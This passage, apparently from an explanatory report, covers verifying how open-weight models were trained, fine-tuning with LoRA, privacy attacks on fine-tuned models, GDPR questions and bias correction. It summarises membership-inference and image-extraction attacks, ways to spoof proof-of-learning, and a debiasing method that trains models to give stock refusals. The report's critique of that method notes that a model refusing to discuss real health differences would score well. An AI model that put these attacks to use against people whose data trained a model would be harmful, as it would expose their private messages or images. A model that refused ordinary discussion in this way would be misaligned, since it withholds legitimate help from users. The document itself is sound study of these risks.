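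| Attested hardware | A particular program read particular data and produced particular weights | The chip maker and the security of the chip |

In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training. A verifier reruns some of the training between checkpoints, typically where the weights changed most, and checks that the results are close to the saved checkpoints. Even honest reruns differ slightly on different hardware, so the verifier has to allow some error, which a dishonest developer can exploit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that later work found ways to produce false proofs with little computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that a provably secure version requires a better theory of how training works.

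Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a check on the data itself. A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used. Their method caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But it is a statistical test, and Donaghy and colleagues object that it could miss the few documents needed for a backdoor.

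A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was done correctly, which others can check without seeing its secret inputs. The guarantee is strong, but Arun and colleagues report that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. For VGG-11, an old image-recognition model, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving all of OPEN-1B's steps would take more than two years, and the actual time would be longer because each of its steps is a far bigger calculation.

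*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this computation by testing the finished model instead. The developer publishes a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. An auditor could use this method to check a closed model's claimed abilities, or to look for signs that it has memorised a passage. But the proof doesn't show which data produced the weights, and anyone can run the same tests on an open-weight model without a proof.

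Attested hardware uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or change. The chip signs a report that identifies the program running in that environment. The training program adds hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced to the report, and users can compare these with hashes of the published files.

So far, according to Zingg and colleagues, developers have used this only to train small models or to fine-tune existing ones. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that most available environments protect only a computer's main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer NVIDIA hardware that extends the protection to GPUs and the connections between them. For running models rather than training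 them, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

The signed report can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU can destroy the whole guarantee. The survey adds that recent designs have given up resistance to physical attacks to gain speed, which is a serious weakness when the developer being checked owns the machines. Training in a cloud company's data centre would make tampering harder, but users would then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

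## How does fine-tuning on your own data work, and what can it expose?

People who download an open-weight model usually can't verify what its developer trained it on, but they can fine-tune it on data they choose. An illustrator can fine-tune an image model on old drawings, and a language community can fine-tune a chatbot on its own stories and letters. A dataset that a person or community gathers from or about itself can be tiny. *Towards Personalizing Generative AI with Small Data for Co-Creation* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2024) reports that artists on one training platform often uploaded fewer than 100 images. With so few examples, training usually repeats each one many times, which is one reason fine-tuned models reveal their training data more readily than pretrained ones.

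### From examples to a finished model

The first step is to choose a base model. Its licence has to permit the planned use, and it has to fit on the available hardware. It should also be fairly good at the task already, since a few hundred pictures can teach an image model a new style but not how to draw people.

The next step is to gather and describe the examples. For a chatbot, each example pairs a question with a good answer. For an image model, each picture needs a caption, which normally includes a made-up "trigger word" that users later put in a prompt to call up the new subject or style. In *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used software to tag each training image, then deleted the tags that described the subject. If the captions for a stuffed toy mention the sofa and the lighting but not the toy's long ears, the model learns to connect the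 ears with the trigger word. Yeh and colleagues warn that a caption with only "a photo of" and the trigger word can give poor results.

Before training, it is wise to hold back some examples for testing. Near-duplicates, such as photographs from the same session, should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model that has only memorised a training photograph will seem to do well on a similar one in the test set.

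Fine-tuning a language model works like pretraining, but on a smaller dataset. Most image generators are diffusion models. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step.

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. With a language model, the trainer can measure after each epoch how well the model predicts the training examples and examples held back from training. At first it gets better at both. When it keeps improving only on the training examples, it has begun to learn their exact wording, and the trainer should stop.

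People mostly have to judge fine-tuned image models by looking at their output. Yeh and colleagues recommend testing with captions from the training set, prompts that put the subject in new situations, and prompts without the trigger word. The last kind shows whether the new style has spread to the model's other images. For a fair comparison with the base model, both should get the same prompt and the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise.

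In Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?*, Noam Elcott and Tim Trombley of Columbia University describe fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on photographs from the Great Depression, using about 1,000 by Dorothea Lange and, separately, 1,400 by Gordon Parks. When they asked the base model for a Lange photograph of a mother and child on a truck, it produced smooth skin and gleaming teeth. The fine-tuned model's image looked much more like Lange's work, though the hands were still garbled.

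They saved a copy of the model after each of ten epochs and compared the copies using the same seed. They never judged the last copy the best. By then, one boy's baseball cap had turned into a strange mass of textures. They also noticed unintended changes. Portraits of a banker, a doctor and a lawyer mostly looked like women at one epoch and like men at the next, and nothing in the procedure explained why.

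### How LoRA reduces the number of trained weights

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that it requires 60 gigabytes of GPU memory for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs about 16 gigabytes for the same model, or 6 if the base model is stored at lower precision.

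Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. Their product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the two can be added. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and *α* sets its strength. Training changes only the numbers in *A* and *B*.

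At rank 16, *A* and *B* together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. The original matrix contains 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, so LoRA trains 0.8% as many numbers. A higher rank lets the adapter learn more detail but takes more memory. Yeh and colleagues suspect that large datasets, or ones very unlike the pretraining data, need a higher rank.

The trained *A* and *B* matrices make up the LoRA adapter, which people can save and share separately from the base model. According to *LoRAShield* (2025), an adapter for an image model typically takes up about 100 megabytes, while a full model often takes more than 5 gigabytes. Users can adjust an adapter's strength or load several at once, for example to combine a drawing style with a type of lighting.

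### One artist's archive

*BLK-Assist* (Grimes and Harrison, 2026) describes a set of tools built for one professional artist, Adam Dryden. The tool for sketching new ideas is a LoRA adapter for FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model from Black Forest Labs. Dryden and Grimes selected 75 full images and 25 close-up details from Dryden's archive of pen-and-ink and digital drawings. They had found by trial and error that a ratio of about three full compositions to one detail worked best.

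A language model wrote the captions, and the team refined them over several rounds. Adding a mirror image of each picture doubled the dataset. The adapter had rank 32 and *α* = 32, so *α*/*r* was 1. Training ran for 4,000 to 8,000 steps with one image per step, so the model saw each drawing, in either orientation, about 40 to 80 times. The program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, and people chose among the checkpoints by looking at the images each one produced.

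The team ran all of this on a workstation with four GPUs to keep the artist's files off other companies' servers. The hardware was expensive for a household, but a small studio could afford it.

Grimes and Harrison acknowledge that they studied only one artist and did no broad quantitative evaluation. Their work shows that the procedure is practical, but not how often the adapter copies a drawing or how well the method would work for someone else.

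They also write that training only on the artist's own work "entirely sidesteps" the disputes over scraped art, but this is true only of the adapter, not of the whole system. The adapter relies on its base model, FLUX.1-dev, for most of what it draws. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed that model's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it includes other artists' pictures.

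### Downloaded weights or a company's service

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to the tuned model without receiving its weights.

| | Downloaded weights | A company's service |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The user chooses the method, the settings and which checkpoint to keep | The company offers a limited set of options |
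| Privacy | The examples can stay on the user's own computer | The company receives the examples |
| Cost | Hardware and electricity, or rented GPUs, and time to learn the tools | Fees for training and use, but no hardware to buy |
| Permitted uses | The law and the model's licence set the limits | The company's terms also apply, and it can close an account |
| If the model is withdrawn | Existing copies keep working | The fine-tuned version usually stops working too |

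The service may be the better choice for someone who needs a stronger model than any they can download, or who has no suitable computer. But closed image generators give users less control over testing. Elcott and Trombley point out that Midjourney, OpenAI and Google don't expose all the settings available in open models, which makes careful comparisons harder.

Their own training took several days on a high-end computer, and they thought newer image models would take months on the same machine. The Dryden project used one of those newer models, though on a more powerful machine, which suggests that their estimate was too pessimistic for small datasets. People who can't afford such a machine can rent GPUs from a cloud company. They keep the trained weights, but they have to trust the company with their examples.

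Fine-tuning on a local machine keeps the training examples private only if every other step that handles them is local too. For example, someone who uses an online chatbot to caption private photographs has already shared them with the chatbot's provider.

Zingg and colleagues note that nobody can take downloaded weights away, and this independence is the strongest reason to use them. An adapter is useless without its base model, so the user should save both. An adapter can sometimes work with other versions of its base model, but it won't fit a new model whose matrices have different sizes. The original examples and captions are therefore worth keeping even longer than the adapter.

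### What published training data adds

Someone who can search the base model's training data can find out what the data lacks. A community that speaks a small language could count the documents in its language, and might find plenty of news but no recipes or children's stories. It could then focus on collecting those. An artist fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION's image dataset, could look up how the dataset's captions describe ink drawings and use similar words in their own captions.

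The search can also show whether any of the held-back stories were already in the pretraining data, which would make fine-tuning look more successful than it was.

Published training data can also help a model keep its old abilities. A model fine-tuned only on one family's letters may get worse at everything else. One remedy is to mix some of the original training data with the new examples. Without that data, people have to find substitutes. Some who fine-tune an image model on one dog add pictures of other dogs, known as regularisation images, so that the model doesn't start making every dog look like that one.

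This may or may not make a model less biased. None of it is possible with FLUX.1-dev, whose users have to guess from its outputs what the model lacks.

### How fine-tuned models reveal their examples

Fine-tuned models give away far more than OLMo 2 did in the pretraining experiment, where Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of documents with 1% false alarms. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on 10,000 short passages of news text. With the same rate of false alarms, they detected these shares of the training passages:

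| Base model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Their method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. It looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model guesses wrongly, because training on a passage tends to make the right token more probable even where the model's first guess is still wrong. For each such token, the program calculates

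*δ* = log *p*<sub>fine-tuned</sub>(correct token) − log *p*<sub>base</sub>(correct token).

It then divides the total of the increases by the total of the decreases. If the increases add up to 6 and the decreases to 2, the score is 3. A high score suggests that the passage was in the training data. The passage only has to be run through each model once.

The base model is a very good reference because it differs from the fine-tuned model only by the fine-tuning. If its weights are open, anyone can get it. Ran and colleagues add that people who share an adapter usually name its base model, since nobody could use the adapter without knowing which model it was made for.

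Stopping fine-tuning at the right time doesn't prevent the training texts from being detected. Ilić and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on held-back text, as a careful trainer would, and still detected nearly every training passage from the fully fine-tuned Llama. In another test on GPT-2 XL, 54.1% of the training texts were detectable after a single epoch.

LoRA reduces the risk, but how much depends on the data. Ilić and colleagues detected 46.7% of the passages used to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 on a different collection of news text. They tried only one combination of rank and *α*. Ran and colleagues also found substantial leakage from adapters trained on medical exam questions, with an AUC of 0.775, where guessing would give 0.5.

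These tests require the attacker to have the text already, but they can still do harm. Suppose a support group for people with an illness fine-tunes a chatbot on its members' messages and publishes the adapter. An employer with a copy of one message could test whether it was in the training data and learn that its author probably belonged to the group. A stranger without any of the messages might still get the chatbot to repeat parts of them.

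Fine-tuned image models can reveal whole training pictures. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) generated images while exaggerating the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base model. They made 50 images for every training picture, grouped similar ones and kept the most typical image from each group.

The attack reportedly recovered about 20% of the training images in most cases, but results varied widely. For training sets of four to six photographs of an object, and with a strict standard for a match, it recovered 25% of the images from models with most of their weights fine-tuned and 4% from LoRA adapters. For models that people had posted on Hugging Face, the figures were 13% and 2%. The tests mostly assumed that the attacker knew the captions. Distorting the training images made recovery much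 harder, but it left the models' own images largely unusable.

Researchers can find out whom an adapter depicts even if the uploader gives it a vague title and doesn't name the subject. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. An adapter changes the model's output strongly for some inputs and hardly at all for others. The method uses the adapter's weights to search for prompts that should produce a strong change. It then generates images for the best few prompts, with and without the adapter, and compares them.

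Qiu and colleagues designed the method for websites that need to check uploads. They cite an earlier study of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that flagged 15.27% of 221,304 models as targeting real people. Anyone who downloads an adapter could also use the method.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let *M* be the training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

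Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + *δ*.

Here *δ* is a very small allowance for failure, unrelated to the *δ* in the previous formula. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. To meet this condition, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change that is too large, and adds random noise to the total.

The guarantee limits every possible membership test, including ones not yet invented. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples, it can correctly flag at most about *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × 1% of the training examples. That is 2.7% when *ε* is 1 and 20% when *ε* is 3. When *ε* is 8, the formula allows nearly 100%, so the guarantee is very weak, even if real attacks identify fewer examples.

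The noise also makes the model learn less. This hurts small datasets most, because there are fewer examples to average the noise out. Ran and colleagues tried differential privacy on LoRA adapters for language models and found that it didn't both reduce the risk and keep the models useful. Two simpler measures did better: leaving some layers out of the fine-tuning, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training. Neither gives a guarantee, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The study covered only three models and three datasets, and a trainer with far more data might get a better result from differential privacy.

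The standard differential privacy guarantee also applies to each example rather than each person, so someone who wrote 50 of the messages in a dataset gets much weaker protection than someone who wrote one. Differential privacy can't hide the person a model is meant to imitate, because the model would then fail at its purpose.

### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, considered whether a trained model can itself contain such data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could obtain personal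 data about the people in its training set, whether by extracting the data from the model or by asking it questions. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

Some fine-tuned models clearly fail this test. The Opinion gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic that voice. The same reasoning seems to cover an image adapter made to draw a particular person.

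A chatbot fine-tuned on a group's messages is a harder case because nobody designed it to give out personal data. Publishing the weights makes anonymity harder to claim, since anyone can compare the model with its base model and run the tests described above.

Whether data counts as personal may soon depend more on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, and the consultation was due to close on 30 October 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026), the draft would allow the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply that to models, an adapter could be anonymous for an unconnected company but personal data for an employer who has some of the original messages.

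The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. This exemption probably covers someone who fine-tunes a model on their own messages and keeps it at home, but not someone who publishes the model for anyone to download. Messages also contain other people's words, and those people may not know about the training.

The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 4 December, calls training AI models on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could read, but they have now promised not to. The statement concerns large technology companies, so it doesn't settle what a small community may do with its members' consent.

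If a business uses someone else's adapter and it still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the business to have made an appropriate check that the adapter's developer didn't obtain the data unlawfully. That is difficult when uploaders don't say what data they trained the adapter on, and most uploaders on Hugging Face don't.

### Why deletion fails once copies circulate

In many cases, the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. If someone leaves the support group and wants their messages removed, deleting the messages from the dataset doesn't change an adapter already trained on them. The reliable solution is to train a new adapter without them, which takes fairly little computing for a small dataset if the group has kept its other examples and settings.

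Retraining a large base model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model forget selected data, known as unlearning. Zingg and colleagues conclude that these methods aren't robust.

If the group has published its adapter, even retraining only fixes its own copy. The group can delete the old file from Hugging Face, but not from the computers of people who downloaded it. Some of those people may have merged it into other models and shared those under new names. When someone asks an organisation to erase personal data it has made public, the GDPR requires the organisation to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. But an uploader often doesn't know who downloaded the file, and can't force anyone to delete it.

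In this respect, a company's fine-tuning service can protect people better than a published adapter. The fine-tuned weights stay on the company's servers, so if the company honours a deletion request, no copies should remain elsewhere. A group that keeps its adapter on its own computer has the same advantage until it shares the file.

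## Which base-model biases can fine-tuning correct, and which remain?

Many people fine-tune a model because the base model misrepresents them or knows too little about them. A few hundred examples can fix some of these problems, but fine-tuning can also leave a problem in place or move it to another group. The outcome depends partly on what is wrong with the base model, and people use the word "bias" for several different faults.

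### Four kinds of bias

A model may lack knowledge of a group or style because its training data contained very little about it. A few dozen pictures can supply a missing style if the model can already draw the subjects. Facts are harder to supply. Two hundred photographs from Nigeria can teach a model how some buildings and clothes look, but they can't teach it about a festival that none of them shows.

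A model with a skewed default can produce several kinds of output but nearly always produces the same one when the prompt leaves the choice open. For example, it may draw a man whenever someone asks for a doctor, even though it can draw a woman doctor on request. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can often shift a default, because the model can already produce the alternatives and only has to produce them more often. However, the shift may also affect prompts for which the old default was right.

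Stereotyped associations link a group with a trait or a job, such as women with nursing. The base model learned these links from a huge number of sentences, and they can affect many tasks. Fine-tuning might change how the model answers one kind of question without changing how it writes stories or ranks job applications. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) add in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that removing stereotypes from a small fine-tuning dataset may not be enough, because the model has already learned them and may need examples that contradict them.

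Unequal accuracy means that a model makes more mistakes for some people, such as those who write English as a second language, than for others. Fine-tuning can correct this only if the dataset includes the kind of input that the model misreads, paired with correct answers. For example, training on stories about immigrants won't help a model that misreads immigrants' grammar.

A detailed prompt can help distinguish missing knowledge from a skewed default. If a model draws a Korean wedding correctly when the prompt describes the clothes and the room, but not when the prompt is just "a wedding in Korea", the model has at least some of the knowledge.

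### Teaching image models a culture or a style

Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (*SCoFT*, 2024) tried to correct Stable Diffusion's pictures of China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. Earlier projects had adapted image models to Chinese and Japanese culture with millions of pictures, but many cultures don't have that many pictures online. The team used only 150 to 200 per country, collected by at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person contributed 20 to 30 captioned images, from web searches or their own cameras, on subjects such as food, clothing, architecture and religion.

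The team also trained the new version on Stable Diffusion's own mistakes. For each photograph, it had the original model generate five images with the same layout, then trained the new version to produce images that resembled the photograph and differed from those five. Because the layouts matched, the photograph and the generated images differed mainly in how they depicted the culture. Another part of the training discouraged the model from copying the photographs.

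In a survey, 51 people from the five countries ranked images from the original model and three fine-tuned versions, making 766 comparisons. They found the fine-tuned models' images more culturally relevant and less offensive, and the full SCoFT method did best. People judged only images of their own country, so the survey doesn't show whether a model fine-tuned on Nigerian photographs got worse at depicting Ghana.

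Fine-tuning can teach an artistic style with far fewer examples. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2025) trained an image model called Blank Canvas Diffusion on 9.11 million photographs, after filtering out most pictures that contained art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images and found that 0.71% still contained art, such as a sculpture or a logo, whereas they estimate that about a third of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images did. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist.

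Survey participants looked at three works by an artist and chose which of two generated images better matched the style. They chose images from Blank Canvas with an adapter 76.2% of the time over those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the artist's name in the prompt, but only 31.5% of the time over those from Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a style-transfer technique. StyleAligned worked much less well on Blank Canvas, so training on a lot of art still helps a model.

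Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images had most influenced some of the results. For an image in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings, but for images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, they were ordinary photographs. The adapter could rely on what the base model had learned from photographs about shapes, colours and scenes, which probably makes a missing style one of the easiest gaps to fill. The SCoFT team, however, found that fine-tuning methods that work well for styles and characters struggle with something as complex as a culture.

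### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

To test a language model's opinions, researchers can compare its answers with those that people gave in a survey. Suppose a question has four answers, running from "not at all important" (1) to "very important" (4):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
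| Model after fine-tuning | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The Wasserstein distance measures how many of the model's answers would have to move, and how far, to match the people's answers. For a question with *n* ordered answers, the normalised distance is

*W* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ |*F*<sub>people</sub>(*k*) − *F*<sub>model</sub>(*k*)|,

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at *k* or lower, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n* − 1. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of answers match exactly, and 1 means that they are at opposite ends of the scale.

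Here the running totals are 10%, 30% and 70% for the people, and 40%, 70% and 90% for the model before fine-tuning. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.30. After fine-tuning, the model's totals are 20%, 50% and 80%. The differences then add up to 0.4, so the distance falls to 0.13.

A lower distance doesn't always mean that a model better represents the variety of people's opinions. A model that always answered 3 would score 0.23, better than the original model, even though it gave everyone the same opinion.

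### When a correction moves the bias

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026) used this measure to test three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, the Polish model Bielik with 11 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in dozens of countries. The study used one question, which asks respondents how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, Slovaks 6.4 and Americans 6.7. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which wasn't in that round of the survey.

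Czolgowski and Iyasele divided the respondents by country, sex, age and education, and kept the 63 groups with at least ten people. For each group, they gave the model a persona (a short description of such a person) and asked it the question 100 times.

None of the models did best on personas from its home country. Qwen did worst on Chinese personas, with an average distance of 0.436, because it usually answered 7 or 8 whatever the persona. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the people who rated Qwen's answers during training preferred those that were respectful about God, but they didn't test this.

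They then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen with LoRA, each on the five groups it represented worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. Each training example paired a survey question with the group's most common answer, giving 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. The examples covered subjects such as politics and family but left out religion, so the question about God was not in either model's fine-tuning data. Training took less than 15 minutes on one GPU.

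Bielik's distance fell for all five target groups, by an average of 16.8%. Qwen's rose for four of its five, and by 13.9% on average, although this wasn't statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. The other 58 groups changed too:

| Groups left out of the training | Change for Bielik, trained on American answers | Change for Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
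| Chinese | +50.2% (20 of 23 groups worse) | +27.6% (16 of 18 worse) |
| Slovak | −10.4% (20 of 23 better) | +1.6% (10 of 23 worse) |
| American | +6.3% (6 of 12 worse) | −13.5% (15 of 17 better) |

A single average would have hidden this, because the overall change across the 58 groups was small and not statistically significant for either model. Before fine-tuning, Bielik's five worst-served groups were all Americans aged 18 to 64. Afterward, the five worst-served groups were all Chinese, four aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. The distance for the worst-served group rose from 0.365 to 0.439.

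The 50.2% increase is less dramatic in absolute terms. Bielik's average distance for Chinese groups rose from 0.173 to 0.250, about where the Slovak groups started. Its three country averages ended up closer together, but its average over all 63 groups rose from about 0.23 to 0.245, so it matched people slightly less well overall.

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter raised Bielik's answers for everyone, which brought them closer to those of the religious Americans and Slovaks and further from those of the secular Chinese. They also conclude that Bielik had learned how particular groups of Americans answer surveys in general, but the evidence for this is weak. Qwen's answers seem to have risen too, even though it trained on Chinese respondents, so training on any group's survey answers may make these models choose higher numbers. Bielik's results improved for half of the American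 groups left out of its training and got worse for the other half, which is consistent with this explanation. Training Bielik on Chinese answers would have been a useful check.

It is also unclear whether Qwen did worse because it is much smaller than Bielik, started further from its target groups or had fewer training examples. The study used one question and one wording of the prompt, so the effects may differ in size for other opinions. The warning about averages applies beyond this study, because any adapter can change answers for people who weren't in its dataset.

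### Do corrections carry over to new tasks?

The strongest positive result comes from Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*. They took 385 questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as whether young or old people are more stupid, and reworded each in six ways, such as first calling the question purely hypothetical or swapping the order of the two groups. They paired these questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that," added an equal number of ordinary factual questions, and fine-tuned three models on the combined set.

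Llama 3.1 8B gave unbiased answers to 54.7% of the test questions before fine-tuning and 88.9% afterwards. The other two models also ended up near 88%. Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 54.3% to 53.5%. Putting a few example answers in the prompt instead was much less reliable and reduced Llama's share of unbiased answers to 40.8%.

Salimian and colleagues wrote new test questions, but built them from the same three templates, list of traits and six kinds of rewording as the training questions. The models clearly learned to turn down this type of question, but the study didn't test whether they would write fairer job references. The researchers also scored any explanation in reply to a "why" question as biased. For example, they counted it as a failure when Llama answered a question about sexually transmitted diseases among Native Americans by citing poverty and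 poor access to healthcare. A model that refuses to discuss real differences in health would therefore score well.

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on debiased text and, as a control that many studies leave out, another on the original text. They debiased the text by removing strong stereotypes and adding copies of sentences with male words changed to female ones. If both copies of a model improve equally, the debiasing can't be the reason.

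On several standard tests, fine-tuning on ordinary text reduced measured bias at least as much as fine-tuning on debiased text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored −4.75 on RedditBias, a test built from Reddit comments, where the ideal score is 0. Fine-tuning on ordinary text brought the score to −1.16, and the more careful of two debiasing methods brought it to −1.55. Comparing only the original model with the debiased one would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of debiasing.

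The debiased text did have an effect of its own when the models completed sentences about people's jobs. Converted into percentages, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows, where 50% would be balanced:

| Version | Male words for stereotypically male jobs | Female words for stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary text | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on debiased text | 47% | 74% |

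The added sentences made female words more common everywhere. This balanced the stereotypically male jobs but strengthened the stereotype for jobs such as nursing. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights overcorrected on the male jobs, going from 64% male words to 65% female ones. Adding sentences about male nurses might have prevented some of this.

Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, trained older models on one of two stereotype benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and tested them on the other. They used only 8 or 20 examples for each type of bias. After training on CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3.5 chose the racial stereotype in 12% of StereoSet items, down from 41%. For gender, the figure fell only from 48% to 41%, and it rose to 51% when the team paraphrased the training examples. Training on StereoSet raised gender stereotyping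 on CrowS-Pairs from 21% to 43%. With so few examples, some of these changes may be due to chance, but they are a good reason not to judge a correction by one benchmark.

### Correcting unequal accuracy

In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added errors typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions and misspellings, to three bias tests. One of them, WinoBias, tests whether a model can identify which of two workers a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" must mean the housekeeper, although the stereotype suggests the carpenter.

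On well-written sentences, Llama 3.1 8B was right 89.0% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 59.8% when it didn't. With errors in about 30% of the words, its accuracy fell to 84.9% and 50.5%, which widened the gap from 29.2 to 34.4 percentage points. The gap also grew in the other four models. The models relied more on the stereotype when they had trouble reading a sentence, so poor comprehension and stereotyping made each other worse.

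Marcuzzi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a different set of pronoun puzzles with errors added. They removed every puzzle that contained a gendered word or one of the jobs in WinoBias, so the model couldn't learn the test's answers. They also trained a control copy on the same puzzles without errors. In the copy trained with errors, errors in the prompt no longer increased stereotyping on BBQ, a question-answering test, and increased it less on WinoBias.

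This is better evidence than most that a correction can carry over to new tasks, because the training puzzles differed from both tests and the control had the same answers. But the extra resistance to errors didn't extend to MMLU, a set of exam questions. The method also targeted only the additional bias caused by errors, not the large gap on well-written sentences. The team fine-tuned only one model and generated the errors by computer, so it is still unclear how well the method works for real learners.

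### Does bias from pretraining persist?

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied earlier models fine-tuned for two classification tasks. Reducing stereotypes in a model before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining differences between groups better than the model's earlier stereotypes did. Pretraining still mattered, because simple changes to how often groups and labels appeared together in the fine-tuning data did not reduce discrimination in a pretrained model.

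The newer results also suggest that both pretraining and fine-tuning matter. In the experiment on jobs, training on debiased text nearly removed one association from Llama 3.1 8B but left the opposite one. Görge and colleagues think their dataset of 18.7 million tokens may have been too small to override what the models had learned from far more text. They recommend also reducing bias during pretraining, which few people who download a model can afford to do.

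Some biases come from later training rather than from the base model. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work by David Rozado, who found that most chatbots gave left-leaning answers to political tests, while base models were fairly neutral. When a developer publishes both versions, people can test them with the same questions before choosing which to fine-tune. Someone who starts from the chatbot may have to use part of a small dataset to undo its training.

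A model with a corrected score on one test may still have the underlying association. It may have learned when not to express it, as Salimian's models may have done with their stock replies. That may be good enough for a chatbot that only answers one type of question, but it is more of a problem if people later use the same model to sort job applications.

### Unintended effects of narrow fine-tuning

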